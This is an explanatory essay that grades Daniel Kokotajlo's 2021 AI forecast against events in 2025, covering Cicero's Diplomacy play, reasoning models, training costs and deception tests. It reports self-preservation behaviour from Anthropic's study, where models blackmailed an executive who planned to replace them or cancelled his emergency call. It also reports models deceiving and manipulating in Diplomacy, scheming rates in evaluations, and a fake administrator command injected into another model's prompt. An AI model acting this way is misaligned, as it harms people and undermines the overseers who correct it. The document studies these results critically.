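# Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast for AI in 2025 and how it held up

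## What the scenario said and how it has been scored

*What 2026 looks like* (2021) is a forecast of how artificial intelligence might develop, written as a story with one section for each year from 2022 to 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo posted it on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, a web forum for discussing rationality and the risks of AI. The best-known language model at the time was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. ChatGPT came out almost sixteen months after the post.

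The scenario gained new readers in April 2025, when Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a longer forecast in which AI systems speed up AI research during 2027 and may end up beyond human control. People went back to the 2021 scenario to judge how seriously to take the new forecast. The section on 2025 is a good part to check because Kokotajlo wrote it four years ahead and the year is now over.

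In 2021 Kokotajlo worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies how advanced AI could lead to suffering on a very large scale. Its staff page later listed him as a former Lead Researcher. According to his own profile, he had also been a doctoral student in philosophy and had worked for AI Impacts, an AI forecasting project. OpenAI hired him in 2022. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*.

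Kokotajlo wrote the scenario for a workshop on stories of this kind, which he calls vignettes. He wrote down what he thought would happen in 2022, assumed that all of it had happened, asked what would follow in 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He argued in *What 2026 looks like* that fiction writers usually know their ending and arrange events to reach it. He worked forward a year at a time to avoid doing that.

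The scenario describes a single path in detail, with no probabilities attached. Kokotajlo wrote that he had to make things up to be that detailed, and that he sometimes kept a development he found implausible because he could think of nothing better. He fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story. If a story contains ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is about 11%, so it is unfair to fault the scenario just for containing errors. A grader can instead ask how many of its claims came true, and how surprising those claims were in 2021.

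Kokotajlo had planned to continue the scenario past 2026. He told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 podcast interview that he "basically chickened out" at 2027, because AI had begun to automate its own development in the draft and he found the consequences too uncertain to write down. He deleted that part and posted the rest. In a comment on the scenario after ChatGPT came out, he said the unfinished draft had AI taking over in 2027. He thought many readers who expected decades of slow progress had found the published part reasonable without noticing where it was heading.

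### The claims about 2025

The 2025 section of the scenario runs to half a dozen paragraphs. It contains five groups of claims that a grader can check:

- AI systems play the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts. Players of Diplomacy negotiate, form alliances and betray one another, so a good player has to talk well and plan well. In the story, developers start from a large model that has gone through pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text or other data. They make it one part of a "bureaucracy", Kokotajlo's word for a program that combines many model calls into a larger system. Then they train the whole system by reinforcement learning, which means that it repeats whatever scored well. It practises against people too, and a million of them join a website for the purpose.
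- Developers stop competing to build bigger models, which already have trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They compete to make models run longer before answering, inside cleverly designed bureaucracies.
- Safety researchers start asking models outright whether they are aligned, meaning whether they want what their makers want. They also set honeypot tests, contrived situations in which a model could seem to gain by misbehaving. The results are confusing. Some models press a button marked "kill all humans", the press reports it, and few people are shocked, because other contrived situations produce the opposite behaviour.
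- AI systems produce few useful new ideas. Someone reports one good idea about alignment from an AI, probably a lucky hit. At least one LessWrong post that earns more than 100 points from readers turns out to be mostly the work of an AI.
- Pre-training a giant model costs a hundredth of what it did in 2020. Better algorithms and better-chosen data cut the amount of computation tenfold, and better hardware cuts the price of computation tenfold again, so a billion-dollar training run now costs ten million.

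Some of the claims can be graded much more firmly than others. Kokotajlo gave a number for the fall in cost, but people can disagree about whether test results were "confusing", and he hedged the claim about ideas by allowing for one lucky exception. He based the cost estimate largely on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, adjusting it by assuming that costs would fall and algorithms improve about 50% faster in the near term than she expected.

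Propaganda and censorship are among the most discussed parts of the scenario, but they are not in the 2025 section, so this list omits them. Under 2024, Kokotajlo described governments and campaigns using language models for persuasion and for astroturfing, which means posting from many fake accounts to make an opinion look popular. He also described platforms using AI to censor posts and nudge users toward approved opinions. Under 2026, he described an internet that has split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda. He wrote there that the propaganda had kept growing more powerful. This implies that it grew more powerful during 2025, but the scenario does not state this or give an amount or event for that year.

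Kokotajlo's recollection also differs from the scenario on when AI assistants would work well. In 2026, he recalled predicting good agents for 2025, meaning systems that could browse the internet and work for long stretches on their own. The scenario describes the Diplomacy system as acting "in a sort of agentic way" in 2025, but places the age of the AI assistant in 2026.

### Spicer's scores for 2022 to 2024

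The most systematic retrospective is Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, published on 24 February 2025. Spicer went through the sections on 2022, 2023 and 2024 and pulled out everything he could treat as a meaningful prediction, including remarks as loose as "The hype is building". He gave each one two scores, using a scheme from a report by the research group Arb on the predictions of earlier futurists.

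The correctness score runs from 0 to 2. A prediction gets 0 if it was clearly wrong, 1 if the outcome was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was clearly right. The difficulty score runs from 1 to 5:

| Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | already generally known |
| 2 | the consensus of experts |
| 3 | speculative, but in line with the trend |
| 4 | ahead of the trend, or oddly detailed |
| 5 | prescient, with no trend to go on |

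Arb multiplies the two to get what it calls smartness, which has a maximum of 10. It includes difficulty because a forecaster could otherwise get full marks by predicting only what everyone already expected.

The table below shows Spicer's counts by year. The last column is calculated from them, with two points for each correct prediction and one for each ambiguous one.

| Section | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong | Total | Average correctness |
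|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |

Nineteen of the 35 predictions were fully correct, and another nine were at least partly correct. The average falls from year to year, as expected when each section builds on guesses in the one before. Spicer reported an overall average of 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for smartness. For comparison, he cited Arb's figures for the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, 0.82 and 2.50, but called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average.

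The yearly rows in Spicer's table sum to 19 correct, nine ambiguous and seven wrong, but the bottom row lists 19, eight and six. Those add up to 33, although the row gives the total as 35. Spicer recorded 33 predictions by hand, and o3-mini, an OpenAI model he was testing as an automatic grader, found two more. He may have added those two to the yearly rows without updating the category totals. Neither set of counts gives the published average of 1.43. The yearly rows give 1.34 and the bottom row gives 1.39. The difference is too small to change the general result, but the second decimal of the published average is unreliable.

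Spicer did not intend people to rely heavily on his grades. He spent about an hour on them and mostly followed his intuition, with a quick web search where he felt unsure. Readers disagreed with some of the results. Spicer had listed the fading of AI hype in 2024 among the predictions that seemed most off, but one commenter called that prediction "completely on the money". He had listed the size of the largest training run in 2024 among the best predictions. Another commenter pointed out that the model he cited as evidence was trained with less than a tenth of the computation Kokotajlo had named. A different model from the same year came much closer, and Spicer changed the citation.

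Spicer had the impression that Kokotajlo did better on specific technical claims than on broad effects on society, and that he had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do. Most of the 2025 section is technical, so if Spicer is right, it should hold up better than the falling averages suggest. He did not grade that section because the year had barely started. The 2025 grades in the following sections use his correctness scale.

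### The other graders

Kokotajlo has graded himself several times. In the comment he wrote after ChatGPT's release, he said that he still thought the scenario was great, that he was a little less worried about propaganda, and that AI had succeeded at Diplomacy sooner than he expected. When a reader asked below Spicer's post what he would change about 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo said he would put less emphasis on video games, both as a product and as a way to train AI.

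Kokotajlo's fullest self-assessment is *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), an interview with Clara Collier for the magazine Asterisk. Collier took him through the scenario year by year, so this is the only one of these retrospectives that looks back on all of 2025. She found the predictions "frighteningly accurate" but pressed him on the failed ones, including those about propaganda and how fast companies would build new chip factories. Kokotajlo told her that reality had stayed closer to the story than he expected, and that he "kind of got lucky" in getting the exact years right.

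The blogger Scott Alexander gave the most enthusiastic verdict in April 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. "He got it all right", Alexander wrote, before listing some exceptions. The scenario put US restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024 and AI beating humans at Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda failed to appear. The audio version that the SSC Podcast (2025) released on 14 April omits the propaganda item, so the two versions differ on how many large errors there were. Alexander also somewhat overstated how early the scenario was, placing it two years before ChatGPT when the gap was under sixteen months. His verdict was a quick overall judgment, made before most of 2025 had happened.

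Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, reread the scenario in 2025 to decide how much to trust *AI 2027*. He called it surprisingly prescient and credited Kokotajlo with foreseeing language models' failures as well as their successes. Several of his examples come from the 2025 section: the shift to models that reason at length, AI's trouble with new ideas, and alarming demonstrations that people dismiss on the grounds that models will do all sorts of things.

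Some of these graders had a stake in the result. Alexander helped write and publicize *AI 2027*, and he praised the 2021 scenario in the same post that introduced the new forecast, which a good record for Kokotajlo made more credible. Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author of *AI 2027*, commented on Spicer's draft scores, and Spicer then changed several of them. Lifland did not review every prediction carefully, and Spicer says that Lifland does not endorse all the scores. Spicer, Ruthenis and Collier were not authors of *AI 2027*, but they all write for readers who already took forecasts like Kokotajlo's seriously. A grader from outside that circle might have split the text into different claims or been less forgiving about near misses.

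### How hard the forecast was

A high correctness score is impressive only if the claims were hard to get right in 2021. Kokotajlo anticipated this argument in the scenario, writing that anyone who later held its errors against his judgment should produce their own forecast from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate. If they could, he would "bow deeply in respect".

Dan Hendrycks came closest to taking up the challenge. He was then a doctoral student in machine learning at Berkeley and now directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The day after the scenario appeared, he posted a rival list of year-by-year predictions. He had spent half an hour on it and asked people not to take any of it too seriously.

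For 2025 he expected AI models to be competitive forecasters on sites such as Metaculus, where people are scored on how accurately they predict world events. A system from the British company Mantic finished eighth out of several hundred entrants in Metaculus's summer 2025 cup, so the prediction scores a 2 if "competitive" does not mean better than the best humans. He also expected publicly available models to be able to answer nearly all the homework and exam questions in advanced American high-school courses. They could by 2025, and in many subjects well before then, so this prediction also scores a 2. For 2023 he had predicted a model accurate enough to pass the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam, and OpenAI's GPT-4 did so that March.

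Three items are too few to give Hendrycks a score comparable to Kokotajlo's. His list also does not really meet the terms of the challenge, because it consists of separate milestones, most of them with no account of how one leads to the next or how companies and the public react. Kokotajlo still welcomed it as the sort of thing he had hoped to inspire, though he disagreed on some points and doubted, for instance, that models would grow as fast as Hendrycks thought. The list is good evidence of how hard the forecasting was, because Hendrycks wrote it at the same time as Kokotajlo and with the same public information. In half an hour, a well-informed researcher could evidently make several correct and fairly specific predictions about AI four years ahead.

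The 2021 scenario amazed Ruthenis, but *AI 2027* struck him as rather ordinary, the default expectation of people who follow AI closely. He had barely known how deep learning worked in 2021, so he suspected that the best-informed people of that time might have found the earlier scenario just as ordinary, and he asked Kokotajlo whether they had.

Kokotajlo largely agreed. He remembered that the predictions had seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else, and that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him the post seemed about right. He attributed two-thirds of the difference Ruthenis felt to how much Ruthenis had learned since 2021, and one-third to *AI 2027* being more cautious, with several authors and more scrutiny before publication.

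His recollection is weak evidence by itself. It is four years old, it concerns people he knew and does not name, and agreeing with a friend's post is much easier than writing one. But it fits with Hendrycks's list, and it goes against Kokotajlo's interest by making his achievement look smaller. It also shows a gap in Arb's difficulty scale, which has no rule for scoring a claim that is "the consensus of experts" (a 2) inside two or three AI companies but looks prescient (a 5) to nearly everybody else.

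Ruthenis also asked whether Kokotajlo's advantage was in making unusually good predictions, or in watching the right things when few others did and extrapolating in a fairly basic way. Kokotajlo saw little difference. In his experience, paying attention early and extrapolating simply is the best way to make unusually good predictions. If he is right, the scenario's record is a reason to trust his sense of which trends matter, but a weaker reason to trust him where there is no trend to extend. He conceded this about *AI 2027*, saying that its first two years continue existing trends, much as the scenario did, and that the forecast becomes more speculative after that.

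## Playing Diplomacy as well as human experts

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe in 1901. Meta describes it as a combination of Risk, poker and the television show *Survivor*. Each player runs one of the great powers, such as France, Russia or Turkey, and starts with three or four armies and fleets. The map has 34 supply centres, and the first player to control 18 of them wins.

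Each turn begins with private conversations, in which players can promise one another anything, but no promise is binding. Everyone then writes orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. The game involves no luck. Every unit has a strength of one, so an army that attacks another army needs support from a neighbouring unit, which often belongs to a different player. To advance, a player usually has to persuade another player to help, and learns whether the promise was honest only when everyone reveals their orders.

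In 2020 the AI company DeepMind built a system for no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk. Kokotajlo noted in a footnote that this system could not play the full game, so his claim for 2025 concerns full-press Diplomacy, which includes negotiation. He wrote that AI would play "as well as human experts", which is a weaker claim than saying it would beat the best players in the world.

### Why talking makes the game hard for AI

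By 2021, AI had beaten top players at chess, Go and poker. Many of these systems learned by self-play, practising against copies of themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the right kind of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

Training a program against copies of itself fails when players need allies, as *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explained. The copies can settle on habits that only they share, and if they talk, they can develop a language no human understands. Even without talk, one program trained this way was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several humans, because it did not act as they expected an ally to.

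Bakhtin and colleagues' system sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, many of them about precise joint moves. If a message does not fit the situation on the board, the plan can fail, or the other player may look for a more sensible ally.

### How Cicero works

That system is Cicero, which Meta's researchers announced in November 2022. Its two main parts are a planning engine that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages.

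The planning engine first predicts what every player will do. It starts from a model that imitates human play, given the board and the conversation so far. It then assumes that each player wants to do well but will not stray far from normal human behaviour. In simplified notation, each player maximises

*U* = *u* − *λD*

where *u* is the result the player can expect, *D* measures how far the player's strategy departs from the imitation of human play, and *λ* sets how much that departure matters. If *λ* is large, the engine expects typical human moves. If it is small, the engine expects players to do whatever benefits them most. Cicero then picks its own best move against these predictions, using a smaller *λ* for itself. The conversation therefore affects what Cicero expects of others more than it restricts what Cicero does.

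The language model receives the plan as an "intent", which lists the moves Cicero is going to make and the moves it aims to get from the recipient of its message. The model writes this message in English, based on those moves. Filters then discard messages that look like nonsense, contradict the plan or would reveal something useful to an enemy. Cicero recalculates its plan each time it sends or receives a message.

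Bakhtin and colleagues illustrated this with three versions of a game in which Cicero, playing France, offered to end a fight with England. In the first, England agreed, and Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, and withdrew its own fleet. In the second, England replied with hostility, and Cicero predicted an attack and attacked first with its fleet. In the third, England agreed on condition that Cicero also moved its armies out of two exposed territories. Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies on the coast, because leaving would have made it too vulnerable.

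The plan also improved the messages. Expert players judged 87% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with the board, compared with 62% for a language model that was given neither the board nor a plan. They rated 37% of Cicero's messages as notably good by the standard of an average human, compared with 21% for the other model.

### How well Cicero played

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. Cicero sent 5,277 messages and scored an average of 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. An even split among seven players would be about 14%. Cicero finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

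Cicero probably benefited from playing in a "blitz" league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn and games finished within two hours. Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that time pressure kept players from noticing Cicero's mistakes, and they expected longer negotiations to be harder for it. Cicero planned its conversations only around the current turn and didn't model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game.

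The opponents also did not know they were playing against an AI. The website warned users in general terms that AI agents might take part, but Meta told the players about Cicero only after the research had ended. *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), an admiring blog post, notes that the researchers did this deliberately. Kokotajlo thinks the secrecy matters a great deal. He told Collier that Cicero was "kind of cheating", because it matched humans only when they did not know what it was. As he remembered it, Meta's team feared that players who knew could trick Cicero into giving away everything it had.

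Later evidence suggests he was too harsh. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) describes 24 games in which the humans knew from the start that a computer was playing. The humans were recruited from Diplomacy forums, included some top players, and had ten minutes per turn. By the end of a game, they could usually tell which players were Cicero. They also lied to Cicero more often than to each other, even allowing for the larger number of messages they sent it. Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games.

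That result is less lopsided than it looks, because copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have won about 14 games. Cicero averaged more supply centres than the humans with each of the seven powers, so it was probably the stronger player. But no game had more than four humans, and a single AI would have a harder time against six people who knew it was an AI and could ally against it.

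Wongkamjan and colleagues also measured persuasion. They asked players to record their intended moves before each round of talks, and counted an attempt as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move they had not planned. Humans succeeded in 21% of their attempts to persuade other humans, and Cicero in 11%. In a separate set of 180 games among copies of Cicero, some copies could exchange meaningful messages instead of random ones. This gained them at most 0.2 of a supply centre on average, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, compared with a gain of 2.8 from playing France instead of Russia.

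So Cicero won mostly through tactics. In 2022, a player who had come third in that year's North American championship said on the blog of Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, that experts considered Cicero's tactics extremely strong, "perhaps expert level", but saw room for improvement in its dialogue. The milestone may have come early partly because an AI could win without being very good at negotiation, which had looked like the hardest part of the game for an AI.

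### General-purpose models in 2025

Cicero could only play Diplomacy. By 2025 people were also testing ordinary language models on the game, with mixed results. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a set of tests of planning and social reasoning, only OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish a minimal single-player version. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, reached 16 supply centres, and o1-mini failed to attack other powers' units to gain more centres.

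In June 2025 the media company Every launched a Diplomacy contest among 18 language models, with seven in each game, and streamed it on Twitch. According to Every's *AI Diplomacy*, OpenAI's o3 schemed and manipulated other models, while Anthropic's Claude often pursued peace over victory. No people played, so the contest could not show how well the models would do against them.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of language models at the game. It introduced a harness, a program that lets any language model play the full game by describing the board in words and turning the model's answers into orders. Each tested model played France in 20 games, with a small model called Devstral-Small playing the other six powers. Larger models generally did better, but between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. Performance also depended heavily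 on the instructions. Devstral-Small won three out of ten games as France with the basic instructions, and nine out of ten after the researchers told it forcefully to attack.

One of their experiments bears on Kokotajlo's worry about tricks. They set up a position in which every power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and had the model playing Turkey try to win the others over. Lies and apologies worked better than honest argument and appeals to fairness, which achieved little. Inserting a fake administrator's command worked about as often as the best other method, and shifted the other powers' attitudes more than twice as far. The model being persuaded was a small one, Mistral-Small, and stronger models may resist better. But a human expert would look for this kind of weakness in an opponent known to be an AI.

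In a 2025 comment on the scenario, Kokotajlo similarly guessed that ordinary chatbots would lose to experts who knew they were playing AI, but would start winning if they could practise against humans on a large scale with reinforcement learning. Nobody seems to have tried this. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained specially for Diplomacy, but the model plays the no-press version, in which players can't talk to each other, so that work has no bearing on the forecast. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that researchers have paid more attention to who wins than to how the players negotiate.

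A more convincing test would resemble the 20-game match in the board game Stratego between an AI called Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew he was playing an AI and could look for weaknesses from one game to the next. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* records 15 wins for the AI, one loss and four draws. Stratego has only two players and no negotiation, however, and no comparable match at full-press Diplomacy appears to have taken place by late 2026.

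### Grading the level and the date

*Science* published *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* online on 22 November 2022, more than two years before 2025 began. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander therefore counted the date among the scenario's errors. That judgment assumes that Cicero met the forecast. Whether it did depends on what "as well as human experts" means, and the table gives correctness scores for four possible meanings.

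| What "as well as human experts" requires | Evidence | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the top of a fast league, opponents unaware of the AI | Cicero did this in 2022 | 2 | 0 |
| Beating experienced players who know an AI is playing | Cicero probably can, but its copies held most of the seats | 1 | 1 |
| Negotiating as persuasively as experienced players | Cicero fell well short, and no later system has shown it | 0 | 0 |
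| Beating experts in long games when they know about the AI | No published match | No grade | No grade |

The second meaning fits the scenario best. In Kokotajlo's story, people flock to play against the AI because its "conversations with a point" are more exciting than talking to ordinary chatbots, so they must know they are talking to an AI. By that meaning, the level of play scores a 1. The date also scores a 1, because the system is from 2022 but the test against informed players was not published until 2024.

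The forecast isn't fully correct on both level and date under any of these readings. It would be if the claim meant only that AI would reach this level by the end of 2025, but the scenario presents this as a new milestone of that year.

### The method and the million players

Kokotajlo correctly predicted the broad design, which put a large pre-trained model inside a bigger system and used reinforcement learning to make it good at Diplomacy. He also foresaw that an AI trained only against other AIs would play badly with humans.

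Meta solved that problem differently. Cicero learned from records of 125,261 games that people had already played online, rather than by practising against large numbers of people, and its training penalised it for departing too far from human play. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* contrasts this with AlphaStar, an AI for the video game StarCraft, which practised against its own earlier versions, a method that would not have taught Cicero how to cooperate with people.

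The scenario also had the whole system trained by reinforcement learning. Meta trained only the planning side that way, in simulated games without conversation, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation. The language model learned by imitating human messages. It had 2.7 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so it wasn't "giant" either. The method scores a 1.

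The forecast of a new website with a million players scores a 0. Meta ran Cicero on an existing site, webDiplomacy, where it played against 82 opponents. In 2025, Every invited the public to watch AIs play Diplomacy, but that falls far short of a million people playing against them.

### From Diplomacy to AI assistants

Most importantly, in the scenario's 2026 section, developers use the technology they built for Diplomacy to train bigger models on many more games, which produces AI assistants that can do serious work. Kokotajlo reasoned that language models understood the world but were poor at pursuing goals. Game-playing AIs were good at that but understood little beyond their games, so he expected that training language models on games would combine the two strengths.

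Kokotajlo acknowledged after ChatGPT came out that Cicero's success at Diplomacy was less generalizable than he had expected. Its planning engine worked with the possible moves in one board game, so it offered no obvious way to book a flight or fix a program. A commenter under *On the Diplomacy AI* doubted that Cicero's ability to deceive would carry over even to other versions of Diplomacy.

Developers did combine language models with reinforcement learning, but Kokotajlo told Collier that his idea of using games was "totally wrong", and that companies had instead built practice environments out of mathematics, coding and web research problems. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same general approach, in which developers train a model on huge amounts of internet data, then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as mathematics and coding.

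These tasks have practical advantages over Diplomacy. A computer can often check a calculation or test code within seconds, while even a fast game of Diplomacy with humans takes seven players up to two hours, and it is hard to tell which message decided the outcome. Coding is also useful in itself. Kokotajlo had also predicted that assistants would play video games with their users, and he gave a similar explanation for why they do not. He said that processing the images would be very expensive and bring in little extra revenue, and that he should have done more rough arithmetic about the business side.

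The predicted route through games therefore scores a 0, although it is strictly a claim about 2026. Kokotajlo would have earned a 2 if he had left out the games, which made the story more vivid, and written only that reinforcement learning would turn language models into useful agents.

According to *AI in 2025*, a review of the year's progress, it remained unclear after two years of trying whether the skills models learn from problems a computer can check carry over to tasks with no automatic check. Persuading a suspicious ally in Diplomacy is one of those tasks.

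## Longer reasoning, tests for deception and cheaper training

### Running models longer

"Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore," Kokotajlo wrote of 2025. In his story, developers have models run longer before answering, inside bureaucracies that AI experts keep redesigning.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network. A pass costs roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use, so the computation behind an answer is about

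*C* ≈ 2*NT*

where *N* is the number of parameters in use and *T* is the number of tokens. A developer can raise *C* by building a bigger model or by letting the same model write more. The extra writing helps because the model can use its earlier text, which lets it split a problem into steps, check a result and start again.

The 2024 section of *What 2026 looks like* described models leaving themselves notes of this kind, but Kokotajlo expected the models to get distracted and drift into gibberish. OpenAI made the method work in September 2024 with o1-preview, the first of its o-series of reasoning models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that led to good answers. On the AIME, a hard American mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 12% for the older GPT-4o.

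The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own training method in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. An experimental version called R1-Zero raised its score on the same exam from 16% to 71% through reinforcement learning alone. Its answers grew much longer during training, although nobody had told it to write more.

Between March 2025 and March 2026, every model that set a new record on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index was a reasoning model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's later o3. The two predicted text about equally well after pre-training, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. Developers made several changes in those months, so it is hard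 to say how much of the speed-up came from longer answers. Still, the claim about running models longer scores a 2.

The bureaucracies are harder to grade. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had meant systems in which one agent calls another and a third reviews the work. Anthropic built a similar system for web research, in which a lead model divides a question among several others. The company reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that the system beat a single model by 90% on an internal test, while using about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a separate web-browsing test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, which suggests that the amount of work mattered more than how well the developers had organised it.

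Coding agents, which edit files, run tests and try again, were the most successful agent frameworks of the year. The programmer Simon Willison felt they became noticeably more useful in November 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI released new models. Bureaucracies were common by the end of 2025, but better models probably contributed more than better bureaucracy designs. This part scores a 1.

### Model size and online learning

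GPT-4.5 is the best test of whether AI companies had lost interest in larger models. OpenAI released it in February 2025, after pre-training it with about ten times as much computation as GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it was poorly received. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

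Making models larger still improved them, though. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models from Meta to estimate how much performance improves with more pre-training, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that trend predicted. But developers could get the same improvement for much less money by other methods.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates this with round numbers. Under the old approach, a company might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training. With the new reasoning methods, it could reach the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training. So GPT-5, released in August 2025, seems to have taken less computation to train than GPT-4.5, whereas earlier generations of GPT had each used about a hundred times more than the last.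 The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on computation for research probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, because experiments cost so much.

Some developers did keep training larger models. *AI in 2025* estimates that training took about 4×10²⁶ operations for GPT-4.5 and about 3×10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, both well above the 5×10²⁵ that Kokotajlo had given for the largest run of 2024. But smaller models with better later training outperformed them, so his description of the year's priorities scores a 2.

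Those priorities did not last long. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pre-training. The measure is a kind of error, so lower is better. Pachocki argued that developers should share it so that they can agree on safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

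The LessWrong user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and that the gains from two years of research then arrived all at once. If so, part of what looked like a change of fashion in 2025 was a technical delay at one company.

Kokotajlo also wrote that models would already have trillions of parameters. In a footnote he said he was counting only dense models, which use every parameter on each input. By 2025 many developers preferred a "mixture of experts" design, in which a model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* says that over 60% of the leading models released that year had this design. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

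The largest American developers kept their models' sizes secret, but Kokotajlo estimated that o3 was equivalent to a dense model of about 400 billion parameters. By his way of counting, the claim scores a 0. If unused parameters counted, it would be at least a near miss, because the Chinese company Moonshot released a model with a trillion parameters in July 2025.

In his forecast, developers were also working out how to make bureaucracies better at online learning, or learning from experience while in use. By the end of 2025, assistants could save notes and read them later, but their parameters generally stayed fixed until the developer trained a new version. Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project has pointed out that *AI 2027* places continual learning, a closely related ability, in early 2027. A comment under a later post by the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov still treats it as something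 researchers have yet to discover. This prediction scores a 1 because Kokotajlo described people working on the problem and did not say they had solved it.

### Tests for deception

In the scenario, honeypot tests produce alarming headlines but shock few people, because researchers can also contrive situations in which the models refuse to press a "kill all humans" button or explain that Islam is true.

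The best-known real example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025, which put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one test, a model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

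In another test, which closely resembled Kokotajlo's button, the executive was trapped in a server room with falling oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation was extremely contrived and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

Kokotajlo's word "confusing" fits the results well, because they depended heavily on the details. Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. A different study, cited in *AI in 2025*, found that ordinary prompts rarely led to scheming, but Claude Opus 4.1 schemed in up to 30% of runs when the researchers took away its tools, and in none when it had them.

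*Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique published in July 2025 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the ape researchers had been too ready to see human abilities in striking anecdotes, and had paid too little attention to how trainers prompted the animals. The critique called for clearer hypotheses, proper control conditions and less language that attributes human motives to models. *AI in 2025* summarises a related objection from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who argued that the tests read like bad fiction, so the model plays the villain the story seems to need.

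That objection has some force, but Claude's 55% and 6.5% are hard to reconcile with it. If Claude was only playing along with an obvious story, it is odd that it behaved so much better when it recognised one. The comparison isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

Kokotajlo meant his example about Islam as a control. If people can get a model to say anything, one alarming answer means little. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong writer, demonstrated the general problem in July 2025. When asked directly, ChatGPT said the US government had not carried out the 9/11 attacks. After leading questions, it called the idea unproven but possible. When Sotala brought up the evidence that al-Qaeda was responsible, it changed its tone again.

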